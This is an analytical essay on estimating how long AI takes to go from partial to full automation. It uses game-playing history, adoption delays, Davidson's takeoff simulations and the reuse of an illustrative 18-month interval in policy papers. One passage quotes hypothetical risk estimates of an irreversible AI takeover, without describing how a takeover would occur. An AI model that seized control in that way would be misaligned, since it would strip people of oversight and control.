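Games give the cleanest measure of capability because a better chess program needs no new wiring, permits or trained customers. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts computers at beginner level in 1957, with an Elo chess rating of about 800. Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but one match doesn't prove that it was the stronger player overall. In 2006 the program Rybka reached 2902, higher than any human rating before or since. Computers took about 49 years to go from beginner level to above the highest human rating.

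Progress did not visibly slow in the last part. Ratings rose by an average of 43 points a year from 1957 to 2006, and by 47 a year from then until 2020. The starting figure comes from a chart without sources, so small differences between these rates are not meaningful, but a serious slowdown near the top of the human range would be visible.

Computers took more than 30 years to get from beginner level at Go to the best in the world. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the end of that period to 2017. The best programs already played like strong amateurs in 2011, so getting from there to the best in the world took only about six years.

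Go also provides the closest example of feedback among these cases. In October 2017, DeepMind revealed a version of its program AlphaGo that had learned only by playing against itself. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten the world's top-ranked player that May. The AI produced the experience it learned from, and progress was extremely fast. But this was possible because the rules of Go determine who has won, and an AI can't use self-play to learn whether it has chosen a good research direction.

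AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* uses games and similar cases to argue that general AI will probably take some time to get from the least skilled human work to AI research. If AI improves gradually at many separate skills, and passes through the human range in each at a different time, its overall ability shouldn't jump. This supports Davidson's assumption that AI crosses the gap gradually, but it is weak evidence for how many years that takes, because the inputs to AI are now growing much faster.

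If, for illustration, effective compute for games doubled every two years, it grew by 7.4 OOMs over the 49 years in chess and 4.5 OOMs over the 30 years in Go. At the recent rate of 10.7-fold a year, the same growth would take about seven years for chess and four for Go. The real growth was probably larger, since algorithms improved and budgets grew as well as chips getting better. Decades of slow progress in a game are therefore compatible with a short interval today, though they fit three or four years better than three or four months.

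### Why slow adoption doesn't rule out a short interval

A long delay in past automation is evidence against a short capability interval only if whatever caused the delay would also slow AI's development. For example, hospitals could still be introducing AI in 2050 even if AI could do every cognitive task by 2032.

Slow adoption across the economy also does little to weaken the feedback from AI research, which requires only a handful of AI companies to use their own products, and they can do this quickly. Claude came to lead a quarter of Anthropic's research within months, whereas AT&T first installed automatic switching 30 years after its invention.

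AT&T is still a warning for AI companies because it was slow to automate even though it made its own equipment, had plenty of capital, and tested automatic switching almost continuously from 1907. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute much of the early delay to how closely switching was tied to the rest of the business. To let machines connect calls, AT&T had to change its telephones, numbers, directories, billing and staffing, and teach its customers to dial. If choosing experiments is similarly central to AI research, a company might gain fairly little from automating other tasks until it had rebuilt its research around AI. That would lengthen the capability interval itself.

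Customers' payments help buy the chips for the next training run. So if businesses adopted AI as slowly as small towns got dial telephones, investors might stop funding rapid growth in compute well before full automation.

But telephone switching is an unusually slow case, which is why researchers studied it. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that hybrid seed corn, vaccines and antibiotics spread quickly because farmers and doctors could use them without changing much else. A forecaster who looked only at those cases would expect almost no delay between a working technology and its widespread use.

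## Adding the interval to a forecast and testing how much the date depends on it

To extend a forecast, the forecaster identifies the milestone that the early date refers to, chooses an interval that starts at that milestone and fits the forecast's other assumptions, adds the interval to the date, and repeats the calculation with different inputs. Most mistakes come from the choice of interval.

The main example below assumes that AI reaches the 20 percent milestone at the start of 2028, although nothing in the evidence singles out that year.

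### Making the start and end points match

A forecast of "partial automation in 2028" could refer to several milestones, and each needs its own interval:

| What the forecaster expects at the start of 2028 | Typical interval | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| AI that could automate 20 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks | 2.9 years | Full automation in late 2030 |
| AI that could automate 20 percent of AI R&D tasks | 4.3 years | Full automation of AI R&D in spring 2032 |
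| An Automated Coder | 1.5 years | Top-expert-dominating AI in mid-2029 |

Someone whose evidence comes mainly from programmers at AI companies is probably forecasting the Automated Coder. Adding Davidson's 2.9 years to that date would give a result 1.4 years later than adding the interval that starts at the Automated Coder.

Adding the interval to an early-milestone forecast gives a date for full automation. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at practically every cognitive task, would come later. Davidson's best guess is that it arrives less than a year after full automation. He expects AI by then to raise the work going into software research more than tenfold, so that the next doubling in software efficiency takes a month or less.

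He mentions several possible obstacles, such as expensive experiments and training runs that last for months. He also mentions that full automation might need so little training, under 10^28 FLOP, that it would arrive before there were enough chips to run many copies of the AI. This last obstacle no longer applies, because the largest training runs have passed 10^28 effective FLOP without producing full automation.

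### One start date with three sets of intervals

Davidson gives three sets of percentiles for the interval from 20 to 100 percent of the economy's cognitive tasks. Adding each to the start of 2028 gives these dates for full automation, in decimal years (2028.8 is about October 2028):

| Source of the interval | 10th percentile | 50th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main simulations (0.8, 2.9 and 12.5 years) | 2028.8 | 2030.9 | 2040.5 |
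| Simulations with lower training requirements (0.5, 1.7 and 6.1 years) | 2028.5 | 2029.7 | 2034.1 |
| Davidson's own probabilities (0.3, 3 and 20 years) | 2028.3 | 2031 | 2048 |

For the lower-requirement simulations, he centred the training requirement for full automation on about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36.

His own probabilities adjust the main simulations in two ways. He adds about 10 percentage points to the chance of an interval under a year, mostly because a sudden jump in ability could close even a wide gap quickly. He also generally lengthens intervals by about 30 percent to allow for gathering data, putting AI to work in research, and moving people to new tasks. The adjustments nearly cancel at the median. Applying them to the simulated percentiles gives a median a little over three years but a 90th percentile of only about 15, so his 90th percentile of 20 years must include some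 extra caution.

The medians for the main simulations and for his own probabilities are almost the same, which hides a real disagreement. Interpolating between the percentiles gives roughly these chances:

| Source of the interval | Full automation before 2030 | Full automation after 2037 |
|---|---|---|
| Main simulations | 36% | 14% |
| Lower training requirements | 57% | 4% |
| Davidson's own probabilities | 40% | 20% |

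The main simulations and his own probabilities lead to much the same conclusion when planning for the next two years. They give noticeably different answers about whether a slow transition is worth preparing for, and someone who looked only at the lower-requirement simulations would think it hardly was.

The results from both sets of simulations include only runs that reach full automation by 2100. Davidson doesn't repeat this condition for his own probabilities, but he derived them from the main simulations, so it presumably applies to them too. If a tenth of the main runs didn't reach full automation by 2100, counting them as very long intervals would raise the median from 2.9 years to about 3.4 and leave the 90th percentile without a date.

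That correction is probably too large for a 2028 start, because the runs that fail are mostly ones in which AI is very hard to build, and few of those would reach 20 percent as early as 2028.

### Why an early start usually calls for a shorter interval

Adding the median interval of 2.9 years to a forecast of 2028 for the 20 percent milestone gives 2030.9 for full automation. In the main simulations, that date falls between the 10th percentile (2029.6) and the 20th (2032.7), and the median is 2043. A 2028 forecast therefore matches only a small and unusual part of the simulations, but the 2.9-year median comes from all of them. Most runs reach 20 percent much later, when AI is harder to build and developers already use a larger fraction of the world's chips for one training run.

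The forecaster needs the median interval among runs that reach 20 percent automation around 2028. Davidson's summary doesn't give it, but the lower-requirement simulations are a reasonable substitute. Their 20th percentile for full automation is 2028.6 and their median is 2033.7, so 2029.7 is not an unusual date.

Those simulations still leave out delays and sudden jumps. Adjusting them for both, as Davidson did for the main simulations, gives a median interval of about 1.9 years and a 90th percentile of about 7.5 years. If the interval starts in 2028, the median date for full automation is 2029.9 and the 90th percentile is 2035.5. A median of 2029.9 is easier to defend than 2030.9 for someone who thinks AI in general is easier to build than Davidson supposed in 2023.

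The median from the lower-requirement simulations is wrong for a forecaster who expects an early milestone only because the first fifth of tasks is unusually easy. One can check for this by asking how much effective compute the forecaster thinks full automation needs. If the answer is still 10^36 FLOP, those simulations don't apply.

The choice matters less for forecasts about AI research. Lower training requirements shorten the median R&D interval from 4.3 years to 3.7, while the 10th percentile rises slightly, from 1.6 years to 1.7. If AI R&D reached 20 percent automation in mid-2026, the lower requirements would move the median date for full automation only from late 2030 to early 2030.

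### Adding ranges instead of medians

So far we have treated the start date as certain. A real forecast gives a range of dates, so adding the median interval to the median start date doesn't generally give the median end date.

Suppose the milestone is equally likely to arrive in 2027, 2029 or 2033, and the interval is equally likely to last 1, 3 or 12 years:

| Start | 1-year interval | 3-year interval | 12-year interval |
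|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2028 | 2030 | 2039 |
| 2029 | 2030 | 2032 | 2041 |
| 2033 | 2034 | 2036 | 2045 |

Adding the median start date (2029) and the median interval (3 years) gives 2032. But if the interval is independent of the start date, all nine results are equally likely and their median is 2034. The median of the sum is later because long intervals delay the date much more than short ones bring it forward.

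The interval usually depends on the start. If early starts always go with short intervals, because AI is easy to build throughout, the only possible results are 2028, 2032 and 2045. If early starts always go with long intervals, because only the first tasks are easy, the results are 2039, 2032 and 2034. The final dates span 17 years in the first case and 7 in the second, even though the forecaster's beliefs about the start and the interval, taken separately, are the same in both.

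A forecaster with access to the individual simulation runs doesn't have to guess at this link. Each run has its own start and end date, so the forecaster can give more weight to runs whose start dates match when they expect the milestone. Suppose a fifth of the runs reach the milestone before 2029, but the forecaster thinks the chance is 60 percent. Each of these early runs should count three times as much, and every other run half as much. The end dates of the reweighted runs are the extended forecast, so the forecaster doesn't need to add a separate interval.

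The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts both the Automated Coder and the later milestones, so a forecaster can reweight its runs to match their own beliefs about the Automated Coder. Halstead did this for the AI Futures Project's August 2026 forecasts, after setting limits on how short or long the later stages could be.

Reweighting the model's runs by date doesn't show why the milestone came early. If the model has hardly any runs in which the first tasks are easy to automate and the last ones are very hard, giving more weight to runs that reach the milestone early won't add more of them.

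### When a wider gap brings the date forward

In Davidson's model, widening the effective FLOP gap without changing the requirement for full automation makes full automation arrive sooner. But if a forecaster starts from a fixed date for the early milestone, a wider gap makes full automation arrive later.

Suppose full automation takes 8 OOMs more effective compute than the largest training run has today. Effective compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year until the 20 percent milestone and by 1.25 OOMs a year afterwards, because AI then does much more of the research. The size of the gap determines how much of the distance developers cover at the faster speed:

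| Gap | Years until 20 percent | Years from 20 to 100 percent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OOMs | 12 | 1.6 | 13.6 |
| 4 OOMs | 8 | 3.2 | 11.2 |
| 6 OOMs | 4 | 4.8 | 8.8 |

Each order of magnitude added to the gap makes the milestone arrive two years earlier but lengthens the interval from the milestone to full automation by 0.8 years, so full automation arrives 1.2 years earlier.

If the milestone is fixed at the start of 2028, the wait before it can't change, so gaps of 2, 4 and 6 OOMs put full automation in 2029.6, 2031.2 and 2032.8. Widening the gap from 2 to 6 OOMs now delays full automation by 3.2 years, whereas in the first calculation it brought the date forward by 4.8 years. Anyone extending an early-milestone forecast should expect a wider gap to delay full automation.

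The same numbers can be used to check whether a forecast contradicts itself. If full automation is 8 OOMs away, growth is 0.5 OOMs a year, and the milestone is about a year off, developers will have covered only half an OOM by the milestone. That leaves a gap of 7.5 OOMs to full automation, which takes six years at the faster speed and puts full automation in 2034. A forecaster who prefers a gap of 4 OOMs must believe either that full automation is only about 4.5 OOMs away or that growth before the milestone is far above 0.5 OOMs a year.

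The change in the total depends on how much AI speeds up progress at the milestone. Effective compute has recently grown by about 1 OOM a year. Using that rate before the milestone and keeping 1.25 OOMs a year afterwards gives totals of 7.6, 7.2 and 6.8 years. At these rates, widening the gap from 2 to 6 OOMs brings full automation forward by less than a year. A wider gap would instead delay full automation if progress slowed after the milestone, for example because developers could no longer find enough chips.

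### Which inputs matter most

Davidson tested each input to his model by moving it from a conservative value to an aggressive one while leaving the others alone. He ranks their influence on the interval as follows:

1. The training requirement for full automation
2. The effective FLOP gap
3. The penalty for splitting research among many people
4. The returns to software research
5. How much easier AI research is to automate than other work
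6. How much the tasks AI can't do hold back research
7. How far extra thinking time can make up for less training

An input can rank highly because the model is sensitive to it or because Davidson considered a very wide range of values. Testing inputs one at a time also misses their combined effects. A high training requirement and a wide gap together could lengthen the interval by more than the separate tests indicate.

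A dated early milestone simplifies the top of this list by leaving the forecaster one large unknown to vary instead of two. The training requirement for full automation equals the effective compute at the 20 percent milestone multiplied by the gap. If the largest run has about 10^31 effective FLOP when AI reaches the milestone in 2028, a gap of 4 OOMs means a requirement of 10^35, and a requirement of 10^36 means a gap of 5 OOMs.

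The inputs to the 10,000 simulations are correlated. Davidson links fast growth in one kind of AI investment to fast growth in the others, higher training requirements to wider gaps, and lower requirements to faster growth in investment. He thinks he made these links too strong, which would make the shortest intervals too short and the longest too long. But every run keeps each input within a range he chose, which excludes values he considered too extreme.

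Accounting for AI's help with research also makes the forecast date of full automation much earlier. With the same distribution of training requirements, Davidson's median is 2043, while the biological anchors method gives 2053. Comparing best-guess scenarios, he attributes about six years of the difference to help from AI before full automation and about two to faster growth in spending on the largest training run. Other changes move the date in both directions.

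Some of AI's help with research comes before the 20 percent milestone, so a forecaster who dates the milestone by extending a trend from before AI sped up research will probably date it too late. Adding an interval that includes AI's help doesn't correct this.

The start date can easily be less certain than the median interval. METR found that changing one assumption about time horizons can move the forecast date for the Automated Coder by 21 years. One AI Futures Project forecaster moved his date by about a year and a half in three months, which is as long as the interval commonly added to it. Better evidence about the start date may therefore improve the estimate of the median date of full automation more than a better interval would. The interval matters more when estimating the chance of a very late date, because its range extends to 12 or 20 years.

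### Objections to the model's surprising results

Critics of the Full Takeoff Model have objected to the finding that a wider gap brings full automation sooner. They argue, in part, that this result depends on how the code spaces out the easiest tasks.

When the requirement for full automation rises from 10^36 to 10^39 FLOP and the requirement for 20 percent automation stays at 10^32, the code also lowers the requirements for the easiest tasks. The wake-up in investment then comes about two and a half years sooner, and the interval is about 8.6 years. In a version of the code that leaves the requirements for the easiest tasks unchanged, the wake-up date stays the same and the interval is about 11 years. Starting from 2028, full automation arrives in about 2036.6 with the original code and about 2039 with the modified version.

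The objection is correct about the code, but the alternative has a weakness too. It sets the requirement for 50 percent automation at about half a percent of the requirement for full automation, however wide the gap. In this example, automating half of all tasks takes 10^36.7 FLOP, compared with 10^35 in the original. AI therefore does less of the research for most of the interval, which probably explains much of the extra 2.4 years. No one has evidence for either spacing, so a forecaster who uses a wide gap should treat a difference of two or three years as noise.

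The choice between the two versions of the code matters less for the interval when the gap is narrow. In one such scenario, AI reaches 20 percent automation at 10^32 FLOP and one clever technique then takes it almost all the way to full automation. In the original code, full automation comes only a little over a year earlier than in the best-guess scenario, even though it needs 10,000 times less training compute, because the wake-up comes three years later. In the version that leaves the easy tasks alone, full automation comes 3.4 years earlier. The interval is about nine months in both versions, so someone who already has a date for the 20 percent milestone can ignore the difference between them.

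In the model, a longer interval means earlier full automation when the gap is the only input that changes. In reality, whatever widens the gap may change other inputs too. If organisations struggle to fit AI into their work, the gap widens, but human tasks may also hold research back more, and few customers may want AI that takes a lot of computing power to run. Changing all three inputs together can make the interval longer and full automation later.

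This objection is sound, and the links Davidson built into his simulations only partly answer it. The main ones connect training requirements, the gap and investment, but they don't connect a wide gap to stronger bottlenecks in research. His finding therefore doesn't establish a general law that a slow transition must begin soon and end early.

A similar problem affects Davidson's argument that the interval is unlikely to last decades unless AI is extremely hard to build. He reasons that AI worth tens of trillions of dollars a year would attract enormous investment and speed up research, and that training runs would grow fast enough to meet any moderate requirement within about ten years.

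The interval could last for decades, even if the compute requirement isn't very high, if the first tasks have plenty of training data and the later ones don't. Progress could then stall and investors could lose interest. Davidson's model can't produce this outcome because it has no separate input for data. A forecast shouldn't exclude it, though it isn't the most likely outcome given how much companies already spend on AI and how quickly AI has improved at new kinds of work.

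For the 2028 example, this is a reason to distrust the 90th percentile of 2034.1 from the lower-requirement simulations. A lower requirement makes a lack of compute less likely to delay full automation, but it doesn't change the chance that a lack of data will. A forecaster can accept the shorter median and still keep a long tail closer to the one in Davidson's own probabilities.

### How an 18-month example became an input

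The interval of 18 months from Automated Coder to top-expert-dominating AI comes from a hypothetical example, so it has less support than the word "estimate" suggests. *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project's August 2026 set of proposals for slowing AI development in the United States, describes the speed of takeoff as highly uncertain. It then gives an example, introduced with "for the sake of example", in which independent risk assessors put the interval at 1.5 years. In the same example, the assessors put the risk of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent at full speed and around 40 percent with limits on risk.

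The post uses this number when it suggests that regulators might limit each company to a risk of about 1 percent a month. A 40 percent risk spread over 18 months and three companies comes to roughly that limit. Spread over 36 months, the same risk would be about half a percent a month for each company.

The economist Li Gan then used the 18-month interval in two papers, published in October and November. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines when a regulator can promise to limit both monthly risk and delay. Gan attributes the 1.5-year estimate to the AI Futures Project and sets the speed of research in the model so that the interval lasts exactly 18 months. The model allows another 12 months before a rival catches up, for a total of 30 months.

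Doing enough safety research to meet the risk limit would take at least 17.2 months, even if a company devoted all its computing power to it. If safety research were less than 57 percent (17.2/30) as productive as the paper assumes, it would take more than 30 months, and the regulator couldn't keep both promises.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses the same 18 months to study a joint pause by two countries. As stocks of chips grow, catching up in secret would take less time. In the paper's main example, the countries have reason to keep cooperating until month 18.9, which is close to 18 only by coincidence.

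Gan says plainly that the numbers in the scenario are judgments and not estimates, and both papers repeat their main calculations with an interval of 36 months:

| Result | 18-month interval | 36-month interval |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest productivity of safety research that could allow both promises | 57% | 50% |
| Loss of AI services to customers over five years, under one policy that keeps both promises | 13% | 43% |
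| Last month in which the two countries have reason to cooperate | 18.9 | 19.1 |
| Risk of catastrophe with a 36-month joint pause | 2.3% | 10.3% |

Every reuse of an interval should include a test like this one. In this test, the length of cooperation hardly depends on the interval, because it depends on how fast the follower could catch up, which both versions initially set at 12 months. The loss to customers and the remaining risk depend heavily on the interval. A reader who remembers only "13 percent" or "2.3 percent" would be relying on a number that someone made up to illustrate a proposal.

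The test may still be too narrow. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project's published forecasts for this interval in late October had medians of 9 to 18 months and 90th percentiles of 3.6 to 15.5 years. Even the forecast with the lowest 90th percentile gives a 10 percent chance that the interval exceeds 3.6 years, or about 43 months, compared with 36 months in the slow case. If an Automated Coder arrives at the start of 2028, top-expert-dominating AI would follow between late 2028 and mid-2029 at the medians, and between about August 2031 and mid-2043 at the 90th percentiles.

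Two papers use the same figure, but both are by the same person and take it from the same blog post. Neither offers new evidence about how long the interval will be.

The 18-month estimate also depends on no one slowing development. The AI Futures Project wants firm limits in place by roughly the time of the Automated Coder, just as the interval begins. It thinks limits in the United States alone could delay development by about a year at most before China caught up. A forecaster who expects such limits could therefore extend the interval to as much as 30 months, moving the date from 2029.5 to as late as 2030.5. An international agreement could add many years. Davidson's probabilities also exclude unusually large efforts to slow down, so they need the same correction.

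### Checking a finished forecast

A forecaster can catch mismatched definitions by writing them out in full. Suppose a forecaster writes, "AI could automate a fifth of cognitive work in 2028, and the interval from there is 18 months", but the 18 months is measured from AI that a company would give up all its programmers to keep. Replacing "there" with that definition makes it clear that the two halves describe different AI systems.

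A less obvious mistake is to count AI's acceleration of research twice. Davidson's interval of 2.9 years already includes AI's help with research, and would be about two and a half times as long without it. METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had become 1.9 times as fast. Dividing 2.9 years by 1.9 gives 1.5 years and moves full automation from 2030.9 to 2029.5, but it counts the speed-up that the model already expected twice. If AI is helping more than the model predicts at this stage, the forecaster should change the inputs and run the model again.

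The same thing can happen at the start of the interval. A growth rate measured in late 2026 already includes some help from AI. If a forecaster treats it as the speed of human researchers alone and then multiplies it to account for AI's help, the estimated interval will be too short.

Comparing the forecast's start date with the usual one in the model that produced the interval helps show whether a median fits the forecast. Davidson's medians imply that AI reaches 20 percent around 2040 in his main simulations. A start 12 years earlier is a clear sign that the overall median doesn't apply. Using the alternative median of 3.6 years from *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* would move the resulting date from 2030.9 to 2031.6.

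If the starting milestone is already in the past, the forecast needs a further correction, because any interval that would have ended by now is ruled out. Suppose a forecaster decides that AI reached the 20 percent milestone at the start of 2025. The lower-requirement median of 1.7 years puts full automation in September 2026, which has already passed. A little over half of the simulated lower-requirement intervals would have ended by December 2026. The median of the rest is about 3.5 years, which puts full automation in mid-2028.

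In the main simulations, about a third of the intervals would also have ended by now, and leaving them out moves the median date from late 2027 to late 2029. The problem is easy to miss because the uncorrected date looks plausible. If AI reached the milestone only in September 2026, almost no intervals would have ended yet, and the forecaster can add the median interval as usual.
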